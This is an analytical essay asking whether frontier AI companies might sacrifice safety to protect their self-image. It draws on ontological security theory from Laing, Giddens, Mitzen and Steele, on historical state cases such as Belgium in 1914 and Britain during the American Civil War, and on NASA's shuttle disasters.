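# Do AI developers give up safety to protect their self-image, as states are said to do?

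## What is ontological security, and which companies is the question about?

Ontological security is a person's confidence in who they are and in their world continuing as expected. A person can have it without bodily safety, and vice versa. The Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing introduced the term in 1960 to describe something that some of his patients lacked. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens then made it part of a general theory of everyday life, and since the late 1990s scholars of international relations have extended it to states. Some argue that a state needs a stable self-image, a settled view of what kind of state it is, and will accept physical danger to keep it.

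A few companies now build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some of them, like states, have a strong self-image, as the careful laboratory or the leading one. If the claim about states also applies to companies, the people who run such a company might give up some safety to keep seeing it that way. Even a company that prides itself on safety might do this, because people hold on to habits that have stopped protecting them, and much of the theory is about why they do.

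### Laing's patients and Giddens's routines

*The Divided Self* (Laing, 1960) starts with a person who feels real, alive, whole and continuous over time, and who can meet the ordinary hazards of life without doubting that he exists as himself. Laing's patients lacked this assurance. Everyday circumstances threatened them, and they put into self-preservation the effort that other people put into getting what they want. One young man broke off an argument in group therapy to tell his opponent, "I am arguing in order to preserve my existence." The opponent, he said, was arguing for the pleasure of winning.

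Laing described three kinds of dread in such people. In engulfment, any close relationship threatens to swallow the self; in implosion, reality seems about to rush into an inner emptiness; in petrification, the person fears turning into a thing. These are fears of losing the self rather than of bodily injury. The patients' defences also harmed them. Someone who dreads engulfment keeps away from others, which is lonely and painful but feels safer than being understood. Later writers on states adopted both Laing's distinction between danger to the body and danger to the self and his observation that people will suffer one kind of harm to avoid another.

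Laing saw ontological insecurity as an affliction of some people. Giddens asked why everybody doesn't have it. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), he points out that no argument can prove beyond doubt that other people exist, or that one is the same person as yesterday. Nuclear war is always possible, and so is a neighbour's hidden malice. Yet most people are untroubled. Giddens argues that their security is a feeling and owes little to reasoning. An infant learns that a parent who goes away comes back, and this early trust works as a kind of inoculation against dread in later life.

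Adults maintain their sense of ontological security through routine. In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens (1984) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge people have of their own conduct. Discursive consciousness is what they can put into words, and practical consciousness is what they know tacitly about how to "go on", such as how close to stand to a stranger or when a greeting calls for a reply. Routines depend mostly on practical consciousness, which is why people seldom notice how much they rely on them.

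Giddens drew support here from experiments by the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had students break small social conventions at a family dinner or on a subway commute. The people around them first tried to explain the odd behaviour away, then grew upset, and finally the interaction stalled. Such a strong reaction to such a small breach suggested to Giddens that minor conventions hold back a good deal of anxiety. The experiments show that breaches disturb people, but Giddens's claim that an unconscious dread lies underneath is an interpretation. Annoyance, or worry about the student, would produce much the same behaviour.

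In *Modernity and Self-Identity*, Giddens (1991) calls the protection that early trust provides a "protective cocoon". It screens out possibilities that would paralyse anyone who thought seriously about them. In one of his examples, quoted in Carrigan's *No of course the roof won't cave in* (2014), a driver slows down after passing a bad accident, then speeds up again a few miles later when the sense of invulnerability returns. The cocoon is useful because nobody could drive while picturing every possible crash, but the sense of safety it gives is no guide to how dangerous the road is.

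The 1991 book emphasizes the biographical narrative, the story a person tells about their past and purpose to make sense of what they do. Tradition used to settle much of who a person was, but Giddens argues that people in modern societies have to work it out for themselves, keeping the story coherent as they revise it. The book's second chapter ties shame to this story. ReviseSociology's *Giddens* (2016), a summary of that chapter, distinguishes guilt, which is about having done wrong, from shame, which is anxiety about whether the story holds together. People feel shame when they fall short of the person they meant to be.

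In this literature, anxiety differs from fear because it has no object to fight or flee. Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, stress that anxiety can lead to compulsive repetition, paralysis or lashing out, but also to excitement and new ventures. They are responding to critics who find the theory too gloomy about change. But if anxiety can produce both repetition and bold experiment, it can explain nearly any conduct after the fact, so anyone who wants to make a prediction has to say beforehand which self-image is at stake and which response to expect.

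All of Giddens's psychology concerns individual people. It begins in the nursery, and neither a state nor a company has ever been an infant.

### How the idea came to apply to states

Jef Huysmans and Bill McSweeney brought ontological security into international relations in 1998 and 1999. In 2004, Catarina Kinnvall applied it mainly to individuals, arguing that people made anxious by globalisation fall back on a simplified picture of their nation and its enemies. Jennifer Mitzen and Brent Steele went further and treated the state as having a self to protect, which critics dispute.

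Scholars of ontological security were arguing with a tradition in which states want physical security, meaning the protection of territory, people and government from material harm. A central idea of that tradition is the security dilemma, in which two states each arm for their own protection, each sees the other's weapons as a threat, and both end up in an arms race that neither wanted. The usual explanation is that each government is uncertain what the other intends. *Ontological Security in World Politics* (Mitzen, 2006) proposes that certainty can also keep a conflict going.

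Mitzen argues that to act on purpose, an actor has to know, at least roughly, which means lead to which ends. It can still know this under ordinary uncertainty, because it can estimate the odds of the possible outcomes and revise them as it learns more. Under deep uncertainty, it cannot assign the odds or even list everything that might happen, so it cannot tell which dangers to confront and which to ignore. Mitzen adds that an actor's goals are part of its identity, so an actor that can no longer pursue them also starts to lose its sense of who it is.

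Routines solve this problem by sparing the actor from having to consider most questions. Mitzen defines a routine strictly, as an automatic response that the actor gives without weighing options or taking in new information. The actor can then choose deliberately, but only on the questions that routines leave open. Many routines need a second party, such as a spouse or a rival, whose predictable responses sustain them.

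Because routines let actors be themselves, actors grow attached to them, whether or not the routines are good for anyone. Mitzen gives the example of a woman who resists the social workers urging her to leave a violent husband. One possible explanation, Mitzen suggests, is that as a wife she at least knows who she is. The case is only an illustration, and fear, money and children would also explain her reluctance. But it shows how a dangerous routine can serve as well as a safe one, since both provide predictability.

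Mitzen applies the idea to the security dilemma, in which two states that each want only to be safe arm against each other because neither can trust the other. After many rounds, neither knows the other's intentions any better, but each knows how the other will respond and can plan around it. She argues that competing, which began as a precaution, becomes part of how each state sees itself over the years. Because neither can be a competitor without the other, each comes to need its rival's hostility. A peace offer then looks threatening, since accepting it would end the only relationship in which either side knows how to act. Mitzen goes as far as to say that such states "prefer conflict to cooperation, because only through conflict do they know who they are." Her examples are the Cold War and Israel and the Palestinians after the Oslo accords of the 1990s, and she says explicitly that they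 only illustrate the argument and that testing has to come later.

One of Mitzen's examples is directly relevant to companies. A man thinks of himself as a stage actor. He takes classes, goes to auditions and talks constantly about theatre, but he works as a waiter, and everyone who deals with him sees him as one. If the auditions go badly, he may slowly become attached to being a waiter because his daily routine supports that identity. Ten years later, he may no longer think a breakthrough role is worth the effort, even though he never decided to give up acting. On Mitzen's view, sincere intention is not enough to sustain a self-image, because other people also have to recognise it and daily practice has to support it. If a person's private aspiration differs from their recognised role for long, she expects them to come to identify with that role.

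Mitzen calls the need for routines a constant, so it cannot explain why one state escapes a conflict and another stays in it. Actors differ in how they are attached to their routines. An actor with a reflexive attachment can step back from a routine, tolerate disruption, and change course when a friend breaks a promise or a rival turns generous. An actor with a rigid attachment treats the routine as an end in itself. Unwelcome information makes that actor anxious, and it clings harder to the routine, even when the routine reproduces a physical threat.

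This distinction could become circular if an analyst infers that a state's attachment was rigid because the state did not change, then uses that rigidity to explain why it did not change. Mitzen suggests signs that one could look for separately. A state with flexible routines would search for a way out of the conflict and debate what the other side is really like, while a state with rigid routines would do neither. Those signs can appear before the outcome is known, which makes them by far the most usable part of the theory for studying a company.

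A routine is harder to define for an organisation than for a person. Schelenz (2017), in *Ontological Security*, faced this problem when she used the theory to explain why the United States tortured prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. She observes that people can easily name their own daily habits, but it is unclear how long a government must follow a policy before it counts as a routine. She found no answer in the literature, so she settled for treating the broad strategies of American foreign policy since the Second World War as routines. That definition is wide enough to include almost any long-standing policy.

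### Steele's alternative: the story and the shame of not living up to it

Brent Steele's 2008 book, *Ontological Security in International Relations*, shares Mitzen's starting point. Mitzen holds that a state's identity depends on its dealings with other states, but Steele holds that it depends above all on the story the state's own leaders tell, which gives their routine policies a meaning. According to a review essay in E-International Relations, Steele adopts Giddens's definition of ontological security as a "sense of continuity and order in events" and holds that states need it even more than they need physical security.

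In this version, a crisis makes leaders see that what the state does no longer matches what it says about itself. They feel shame, and may then do things that look irrational to anyone who considers only military strength and money. Steele's most striking example of honour, the opposite of shame, is Belgium's decision to fight Germany in 1914. His evidence is largely what leaders said in speeches, comments and parliamentary debates. This is a reasonable way to recover a national story, but politicians also talk about honour when they have other reasons for acting.

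Mitzen's and Steele's accounts can lead to opposite expectations about an actor whose conduct has drifted away from its professed identity. Mitzen's example of the waiter suggests that the actor will give up that identity and settle into the role that others already see. Steele's account suggests that shame will push the actor to bring its conduct and its story about itself back into line, even if that takes some sacrifice. Either outcome would count as support for "ontological security" in the loose sense, but the two can't support the same prediction.

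### The companies and what they say about themselves

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The five most relevant here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out how the company will test its models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025. These frameworks are the closest thing the companies have to a written routine for safety, but they are not yet routines in Mitzen's strict sense, because staff consciously apply them and argue over them.

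The companies describe themselves in different terms. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most paid work better than people, benefits all of humanity. It adds that advocacy alone will not achieve this and that OpenAI itself has to be at the cutting edge. Google DeepMind states its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and emphasizes scientific discovery when describing its work. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out a vision of "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which he contrasted with the central automation of work that he attributed to others in the industry. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, announced that its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe, and Musk has argued that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would also be the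 safest kind.

Most of these companies mention responsibility or safety when they describe themselves, but few treat it as essential to what they are. Meta or xAI could loosen a safety rule without contradicting much of what it says about its purpose, which makes them useful for comparison. If all five companies loosen their rules under the same pressure, self-image is probably not the reason.

Anthropic, the hardest case, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It describes itself as dedicated to AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable and safe". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that he and his colleagues founded the company on the belief that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it. On this view, a careful developer could lower the risk across the whole industry,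 compared with a world without that developer.

Amodei calls the means of doing so the Race to the Top. He means showing that a responsible practice is workable and letting competition spread it, rather than building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure.

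Amodei says the Race to the Top strategy works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a "real tension" and says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage it, with many mistakes. He adds in a footnote that a company that is not in the lead can still have some influence, but less.

So Anthropic claims to be both careful and among the leading developers, and it presents its leading position as a way to make its carefulness count for more. This makes the theory harder to test, because self-image could explain opposite choices. The company could hold a model back to protect its image as the careful developer, or release a stronger one to protect the leading position that carefulness supposedly requires. An explanation based on self-image is therefore weak unless its proponents specify which part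 of that image will prevail and when.

The essay is also structured as a biographical narrative. It opens with Amodei's years as a biologist hoping to treat the diseases that had affected his family, then moves to his early work on AI risk in 2016 and the founding of Anthropic. "Our theory of change remains the same today," he writes, just before explaining why the industry now has to slow down. This closely fits Giddens's description of a story that stays coherent under continual revision. Amodei also shows signs of a reflexive attitude. He admits errors, names the weak point in his own strategy, and says that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Still, what a chief executive writes while proposing legislation, even sincerely, is weak evidence of how a company behaves when a safeguard gets in the way of a launch.

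Anthropic's image of itself as careful is also commercially useful. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates the company has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. But a reputation that attracts scarce engineers is worth money, and a company might protect it at considerable short-term cost for that reason alone.

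## How strong is the evidence that states accept danger to protect their self-image?

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of historical cases that scholars picked because they seemed to fit the theory. The cases make it believable that leaders care what kind of country they lead and will sacrifice something for it. They are much weaker evidence that leaders will accept danger for it. Of the main cases, only Belgium in 1914 clearly put its existence at risk, and its leaders also had ordinary strategic reasons to fight.

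### What Mitzen's two examples can support

Because Mitzen offered the Cold War and the Oslo peace process only as illustrations, they can show that her idea is coherent but not how often states behave this way. She started from two rivalries that had already lasted for decades. Someone who followed a hundred rivalries from their first year might find that most ended sooner.

Mitzen also admits that a need all states share cannot explain why they behave differently, which matters more for prediction than her other admission. Any difference has to come from how rigidly states hold their routines, and she leaves it to later researchers to work out how to measure that rigidity and what produces it. Until they do, the theory supports at most a general expectation that old rivalries will end more rarely and more slowly than the material stakes would suggest. Mitzen does offer one hypothesis of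 this kind, that states which reason their way out of entrenched conflicts should be "few and far between".

The end of the Cold War is a difficult case for that hypothesis. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union signed a treaty scrapping a class of missiles and withdrew its army from Afghanistan. American officials at first saw such moves as tricks, and Mitzen notes that they changed their minds only after others had begun to treat the Soviet Union as a state that wanted security. She emphasizes the officials' initial refusal, but a critic could emphasize that the two states ended a forty-year rivalry within a few years. Because Mitzen doesn't say how long attachment should delay a settlement, the case can be used to support either view.

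The Oslo case has a different problem. Mitzen blames the agreement's failure partly on the lack of new shared routines in which each side could act as a partner. But she also describes Israel using loopholes in the agreement to build settlements, and the Palestinians doing too little to curb terrorism. Each side therefore had good reason to distrust the other, whether or not it was attached to the conflict. Mitzen accepts that leaders may also prolong a conflict for instrumental reasons, and she presents her account as a complement to existing explanations. This position is modest and sensible, but it makes the account hard to test, because a test needs a case where the explanations imply different outcomes.

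Mitzen's best evidence that the distrust came from more than individual judgement is from the political scientist Deborah Larson. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan distrusted Moscow's moves much as Richard Nixon, John F. Kennedy and John Foster Dulles had before him, though the four men had quite different temperaments. Mitzen suggests that the relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union caused this distrust. But all four men also faced a hostile nuclear power, which might have been enough to explain it.

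### Belgium in 1914

On 2 August 1914 Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to let the German army through to France. Germany promised to leave after the war and pay for any damage, but threatened to treat Belgium as an enemy if it refused. Belgium refused, and German troops killed more than 5,000 civilians in the first months and occupied nearly the whole country for four years.

Belgium's decision to fight is one of three cases in Brent Steele's 2008 book. According to a review in E-International Relations, Steele concluded that Belgium's leaders fought for honour and for their country's place in a European community to which it had made commitments. He aimed to explain their motives, not the outcome. The reviewer finds this the most convincing of Steele's cases, understandably, since Belgium's leaders knew they faced a far stronger army and could have stood aside.

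But standing aside was dangerous too. The great powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839 on condition that it stayed neutral. By letting one army march through to attack another, Belgium would have given up its claim to British and French protection and relied on a German promise for its independence. Fighting gave it allies, including Britain, which entered the war when Germany invaded. A government that cared only about surviving as an independent state might have made the same choice.

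Honour and strategy both favoured fighting, so public speeches about honour can't show which of them decided the matter. Private records would help if they showed that ministers expected no rescue and resolved to fight anyway. By comparison, Luxembourg's government protested but did not fight when Germany occupied the country in the same week. Luxembourg had almost no army, which seems a better explanation than a weaker sense of honour.

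### Britain and the American Civil War

Steele's most careful case involves less danger. Steele (2005), in *Ontological security and the power of self-identity*, asks why Britain stayed out of the American Civil War. In 1862 Lord Palmerston's cabinet considered mediating, which in practice meant recognising the Confederacy. A permanent split would have weakened a rising rival, and the Union's blockade of Southern ports had cut off the cotton that British mills depended on. Nearly 300,000 people were on poor relief at one point, and at the end of 1863 two in five of the pre-war mill workers were still out of work. But recognition would have meant at least a break in relations with Washington and possibly war.

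Steele argues that the Emancipation Proclamation changed what the war meant to the British. In August 1862 Abraham Lincoln had written that he would save the Union without freeing any slaves if he could, which made it easy to see the South as a people fighting for independence. On 22 September he announced that he would free the slaves in the rebelling states from the new year. Helping the South now looked like helping slavery, and Britain had banned the slave trade and spent decades enforcing the ban. Steele did not have to infer this self-image from Britain's decision, because the idea of Britain as the home of liberty predates American independence, as Campbell (2022) notes in *Letting someone else have your way*.

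Steele traced the change by comparing what politicians said in Parliament, in dispatches and in private letters between July 1862 and the summer of 1863. William Gladstone, who ran the Treasury, told a crowd in Newcastle in October 1862 that the South was certain to separate. By June 1863 he was telling Parliament that a war with the United States would be a war against "our own kinsmen for slavery". The foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, had kept the option of intervention open in August 1862. In March 1863 he reviewed Britain's past interventions in Holland, Portugal, Greece and Belgium, and said that no Englishman need be ashamed of them, because all had served freedom. He said that no interest would induce Britain to set a different example, even one affecting the well-being of many of its own people.

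Steele also considers rival explanations. If the British were only waiting to see who would win, they should have warmed to the South after the Union's defeats at Fredericksburg in December 1862 and Chancellorsville the following May. Yet Russell's speech and Gladstone's second one both came before the major Union victories of July 1863. If cotton had decided the matter, interest in intervening should have grown as stocks ran down around the end of 1862, but it faded. The political scientist John Owen had attributed Britain's decision not to intervene to British liberals' trust in the Union. Steele replies that the ministers who changed their minds distrusted American democracy. When the radical John Bright gave a speech in Parliament praising both emancipation and democracy, only the praise of democracy drew an outcry.

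The timing is still a problem, because the key decision seems to have come before the moral language. Steele counts Gladstone's Newcastle speech as evidence of opinion before the Proclamation, but Gladstone gave it two weeks after Lincoln's announcement. The first British reaction to the Proclamation was indignation, and many people feared that it would set off a slave revolt. After the Union's success at Antietam in September 1862, Palmerston wrote to Russell that only more decisive events on the battlefield could clear the matter up. The cabinet turned down a French plan for joint intervention in November, and as late as January 1863 Russell was calling the Proclamation a war measure "of a very questionable kind". Ministers who had stayed out because they feared a war could have found the moral reason afterwards.

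One private remark does support Steele's argument. After the Proclamation, Palmerston asked whether Britain could recommend that the North accept slavery "without offence to many People here". He was already thinking about slavery, but apparently because of how voters and allies would react. Steele observes that emancipation united Liberals and Radicals who had disagreed about the war, and that the cabinet found this alliance hard to ignore. This explanation from domestic politics assumes that the public had a strong self-image, but the ministers could have been acting on political calculation throughout. Steele concedes that he cannot show that the Proclamation alone caused the change.

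Britain's neutrality is weak evidence that states accept danger, because it kept Britain out of a war, and Steele writes that the country's survival was "hardly an issue". At most, the case shows a rich and powerful state bearing an economic loss for the sake of its self-image. Steele makes a similarly mild general claim when the article discusses humanitarian intervention, which is that states that intervene for reasons of identity compromise their physical security without imperilling it. The stronger claim, that identity outranks survival, has to depend on the case of Belgium.

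### Shame as a motive, and as a lever

Steele's third case is NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which aimed to stop Serbian forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo. The United States had stood by during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. According to E-International Relations, Steele treats this as a source of shame for a country that prides itself on defending liberty, and sees the bombing as a way of making up for it. British leaders compared Slobodan Milošević to Hitler.

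NATO ran little physical risk in Kosovo. Bill Clinton said at the outset that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, pilots mostly flew too high for most Serbian air defences to reach, and NATO lost nobody in combat in 78 days. NATO also had reasons to act other than shame over Rwanda. It had threatened Milošević repeatedly and would have looked weak if it had done nothing, and refugees were pouring into neighbouring countries. A comparison with Congo supports these explanations. A war that grew directly out of the Rwandan genocide had begun there in August 1998, and if shame over Rwanda was driving American policy, one would expect the United States to have acted there first. It did not intervene in that war, where NATO's credibility was not at stake. Shame may still have affected how strongly leaders felt about Kosovo, but it doesn't explain why they intervened there and not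 in Congo.

In a 2007 article, *Making Words Matter*, Steele examined whether outsiders can produce this kind of shame on purpose. In the technique he calls reflexive discourse, a critic points to the gap between what a powerful state says it is and what it is doing, and its leaders act to close the gap. His example is American aid after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. The next day Jan Egeland, the United Nations' head of humanitarian relief, called rich countries "stingy" with foreign aid. He had not singled out the United States, but American officials took the remark personally. The United States had offered $15 million. On 28 December Secretary of State Colin Powell denied on television that his country was stingy, and the offer rose to $35 million. American newspapers kept questioning whether it was enough. On 31 December the government raised the sum to $350 million, and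 in February 2005 President George W. Bush said he would ask Congress for $950 million.

The speed of the response and the hurt tone of the denials fit Steele's account well. A government that did not mind looking mean would have had little reason to dispute a UN official's wording. But the known death toll rose that week from under 30,000 to well over 100,000, and other governments also raised their pledges, including Britain, which went to £50 million on 30 December. Powell also said that the relief effort would let the Muslim world see American generosity, which is a diplomatic motive. The criticism may explain why officials hurried to add $20 million, but the tenfold increase three days later would probably have come in some form anyway, as the scale of the disaster became clear.

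The sums were also small for the United States, and nobody's safety was at stake. An appeal to the same self-image achieved less when acting on it would have required a greater sacrifice. In September 2004 Powell told the Senate that the killings in Darfur, in western Sudan, were genocide, and added that this finding did not require any new action. The United States gave aid and diplomatic support but sent no combat troops. The two episodes suggest that shame can move a government to act when doing so requires little sacrifice.

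### When a state has more than one self-image

Most of these studies give each state a single self-image. Lupovici (2011), in *Ontological dissonance, clashing identities, and Israel's unilateral steps towards the Palestinians*, asks what happens when a state has several and cannot protect them all. He argues that the terrorist attacks of the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, threatened Israelis' lives and, together with Israel's initial response, brought out conflicts between different ideas of what Israel was, such as a Jewish state and a democracy. Holding the occupied territories and their Palestinian population strained both ideas.

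Lupovici calls this condition ontological dissonance, and expects a state in it to try to avoid the choice. He uses this idea to explain two unilateral steps by Israel, the separation barrier it began building in 2002 and its withdrawal from Gaza in 2005. Both let Israel put some distance between itself and the Palestinians without negotiating a settlement, and he thinks they made later cooperation harder.

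Physical security is a very strong rival explanation for the barrier. Lupovici cites Israeli government figures of 55 suicide attacks in 2002, 25 in 2003, 14 in 2004 and 7 in 2005. The barrier was not the only reason for the fall, but the attacks in 2002 gave the government enough reason to start building it, even without an identity crisis. The withdrawal is better evidence. Members of the security establishment warned that Palestinians would read concessions as a reward for terror, so Israel may have accepted some danger by withdrawing.

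Lupovici also considers whether public pressure drove both steps. Between May 2001 and August 2005, support for unilateral separation stayed between 54 and 68 per cent. He says he cannot refute this explanation, but notes that support lasted for years and did not track the timing of the government's actions. He finds little evidence that the steps began as a compromise between left and right. These are fair replies, though they weaken the rival explanations more than they confirm dissonance. Avoidance is also hard to identify, since a government that postpones a painful choice may just be waiting for better terms.

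Unlike the simpler cases, Lupovici's work considers an actor with two self-images that would lead it to act in opposite ways. We may expect such an actor to take a step that lets it put off choosing between them, and a forecaster who considers only one self-image will miss this.

### Experiments and reviews

Quantitative evidence is scarce, and most of it concerns individuals. Mitzen supported her account of human psychology partly with terror management theory, a line of research which found that people reminded of their own death become more attached to their group and more nationalistic. This was reasonable in 2006, but Many Labs 4, a large replication project, has since failed to reproduce one of the field's classic experiments, so the theory now offers weaker support.

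A more direct test comes from Israel, where Riemer (2024) asked whether citizens become attached to their state's foreign policy habits and feel less secure in their national identity when the state departs from them. Hebrew University's *Navigating Israeli Security and Foreign Policy* (2024) reports that the survey company iPanel questioned a representative sample of 600 Jewish Israelis between 28 February and 2 March 2021. Participants read hypothetical scenarios in which Israel followed either its traditional doctrine of striking first or the more defensive and cooperative approach of recent years. Those who read about the newer approach reported 20 percentage points less security. The traditional approach drew more than twice as many positive emotions, and the newer one drew three times as many negative emotions.

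A gap of 20 points is large for a survey experiment, and it supports a premise that earlier writers had mostly assumed. But Riemer defines ontological security as a sense of certainty and continuity of national identity, and a scenario about restraint can lower that score simply because people who believe that striking first prevents rocket attacks feel physically less safe when the government holds back. To separate the threat to identity from the fear of attack, an experimenter would need a new policy that protects people as well as the old one but feels out of character.

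By the university's own account, Israel had been following the newer approach for about two decades. If daily practice gradually reshapes a self-image, as Mitzen thinks, the newer approach should have become the familiar one by 2021. Yet older respondents were the most attached to the old doctrine, which suggests that people keep the picture of their country that they formed when young. That makes sense as a finding about citizens, and it bears on one of Mitzen's arguments for applying the theory to states, that members need a stable group. But it doesn't show that a cabinet would accept danger to satisfy its citizens.

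Researchers at the University of British Columbia designed an experiment on how people respond to threats. *Anxiety in International Politics During COVID* sets out the hypothesis that a threat can make people either more nationalistic or more cosmopolitan, depending on which beliefs are uppermost in their minds when it arrives. This kind of prediction is more useful because the experimenter can control beforehand which beliefs those are, which is rarely possible in case studies.

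Literature reviews don't show how often predictions about ontological security come true. Balkan-Şahin and Çetiner (2025), in *Ontological Security with its Widening and Deepening Boundaries*, collected 163 articles from journals of international relations and political science, mapped their keywords, authors, citations and countries, and added a qualitative overview. This helps show how far the idea has spread. Counting successful predictions would require an agreed measure of ontological security, and Gellwitzki, in *The positions of ontological insecurity in international relations*, still lists as an open question how to tell whether a state is ontologically secure at all.

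### Can the theory explain anything that happens?

Sweden shows why this worries critics. For decades it stayed out of military alliances, and non-alignment was part of how Swedes saw their country. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Sweden applied to join NATO. It gave up a cherished part of its self-image to be safer when physical danger rose, which seems to be the opposite of what the theory predicts. Yet scholars have used ontological security to explain this decision too. *Ontological security-seeking* (Rogers, 2025) reviews a book in which Regina Karp applies the concept to the policy changes in Sweden and Germany after the invasion. Hjertström and Hagström (2025) titled their article on the Swedish decision *Changing identity to remain oneself*.

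Such readings might be right. Swedes may also have seen themselves as good Europeans or defenders of a rule-based order, and joining NATO may have fitted that picture. But if a state can protect its self-image either by keeping its old policy or by abandoning it, no policy could count against the theory. *The concept of anxiety in ontological security studies*, a 2022 review, acknowledges that works using the same approach reach contradictory conclusions for reasons that aren't obvious. It attributes this partly to the concept of anxiety, which some authors treat as preventing action and others as prompting it.

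Steele's 2005 article begins to answer this question by proposing two measures of a bad decision's outcome: the distance between what a state says about itself and what it does, and the remorse its leaders express. An analyst could record the national story before a crisis, as historians can for British views of liberty. If leaders then acted against that story and neither showed remorse nor tried to bring their conduct back into line with it, that would count against Steele. The test works only if the analyst doesn't look for a more convenient identity afterwards.

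Browning and Joenniemi (2017), in *Ontological Security, Self-Articulation and the Securitization of Identity*, argue that the theory overrates stability. They say Mitzen and Steele treat the self and its identity as the same thing, and so reduce ontological security to defending whatever identity an actor has at the moment. On their reading of Giddens, a secure person can cope with change. Giddens himself described blind commitment to routine as "a sign of neurotic compulsion". Holding on to an old identity can therefore make an actor less secure, so dropping it can be healthy.

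They add that Mitzen, in her applied work, studies only actors whose trust in the world has already gone wrong, so her cases can't show how a secure state would behave. This is a serious objection to any general claim that states prefer identity to safety, because the claim may hold only for rigid states. But the objection also brings back the Swedish problem, because if security means the ability to adapt, then clinging to an identity and giving it up are both ways of seeking security.

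In *Enclosing Critique*, Rossdale (2015) raises a more basic objection than the choice of cases. He argues that a stable story about the self often hides who has the power to tell it, and that sorting everyone into secure and insecure leaves out people who don't want a settled identity. His examples include grassroots anti-militarist activists, who treat their own failures and contradictions as a starting point for politics. Applied to a state, this means that a "national self-image" may belong to a government or a majority while others in the country reject it. In Palmerston's Britain, some people saw the Confederacy as an oppressed nation and others saw it as a slave power, so they had to argue about what British identity required before anyone could act on it.

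Kinnvall and Mitzen reply that the tilt towards stability came as much from the cases scholars chose, and from a narrow reading of Giddens, as from the theory itself. This is a good defence against the charge that the theory rules out change, but it doesn't help predict whether a state will cling to its old ways or try something new in a particular crisis.

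## Do other organisations protect their self-image at the cost of safety?

Some organisations do, although in the most closely studied case, NASA, budget cuts and ordinary working habits explain much of what went wrong. Organisations offer better evidence than states in one respect, because after a fatal accident investigators can take testimony and read memos that people wrote before they knew the outcome. Scholars of states have relied heavily on public speeches. AI developers also have staff, budgets and deadlines, so they are easier to compare with other organisations than with Britain or Belgium.

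### How pride can stop an organisation from learning

The standard definition of organisational identity, which Stuart Albert and David Whetten gave in 1985, is what members take to be central, distinctive and lasting about their organisation. Members seldom discuss it until they face a hard choice. In Albert and Whetten's main example, a university is under pressure to cut its budget, and an argument about money can quickly become an argument about what sort of place the university is. They said a university has a hybrid identity because it is partly like a church, with values it should not trade away, and partly like a business. They expected the two halves to clash when money ran short. An AI developer that wants to be both careful and first also has a hybrid identity.

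He and Brown (2013), in *Organizational Identity and Organizational Identification*, distinguish four approaches to the subject. The psychodynamic approach is the closest to Laing and Giddens, because it examines the anxieties that a shared identity keeps away. In its best-known statement, a 2000 article, Andrew Brown and Ken Starkey argue that people draw some of their self-esteem from the organisation they work for, so evidence that discredits the organisation hurts them personally. To protect themselves, members may together deny the evidence, find respectable excuses for what it shows, idealise the organisation and its leaders, retreat into an imagined version of events (fantasy), or let an object or ritual stand in for something they would rather not face (symbolisation).

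Brown and Starkey think people need some self-esteem to work at all, so defending it is not always harmful. It becomes harmful when the defences keep out information that the organisation needs. They recommend that members examine their own assumptions and talk openly about what the organisation might become, which is close to what Mitzen calls a reflexive attachment.

The article is theoretical and reports no new data. Managers also ignore warnings for reasons unrelated to self-esteem, most often because warnings usually turn out to be false alarms. To identify a defence of self-esteem, one would have to show that people demanded much stronger proof of bad news than of good news. The commission that investigated NASA's first shuttle disaster found something like this. NASA had asked its contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe, rather than that it was safe.

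### NASA as a "perfect place"

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986 because hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal, or O-ring, in one of its boosters. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Each accident killed all seven people on board. NASA staff had known about problems with both the seals and the foam for years.

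The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It traced the problem to the success of the Apollo Moon landings, which left NASA's staff with an image of their agency as a "perfect place". They kept that image after the budget had shrunk and the work had changed from exploration to repeated flights of the same vehicle. After Challenger, managers tried so hard to preserve it that they could no longer accept criticism and rejected the advice of one outside panel after another.

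This is almost exactly the claim about self-image, and it comes from an official inquiry with access to the agency's records. But the phrase "perfect place" comes from a 1989 essay by Garry Brewer, a Yale professor of organisational behaviour who, according to the Board's endnote, had no prior exposure to NASA when he wrote it. The Board found that the culture it observed had many of the features Brewer described, especially the staff's confidence that they had unique knowledge of how to launch people safely. That is an informed judgement, but the investigators did not measure what staff believed or compare NASA with a less celebrated agency.

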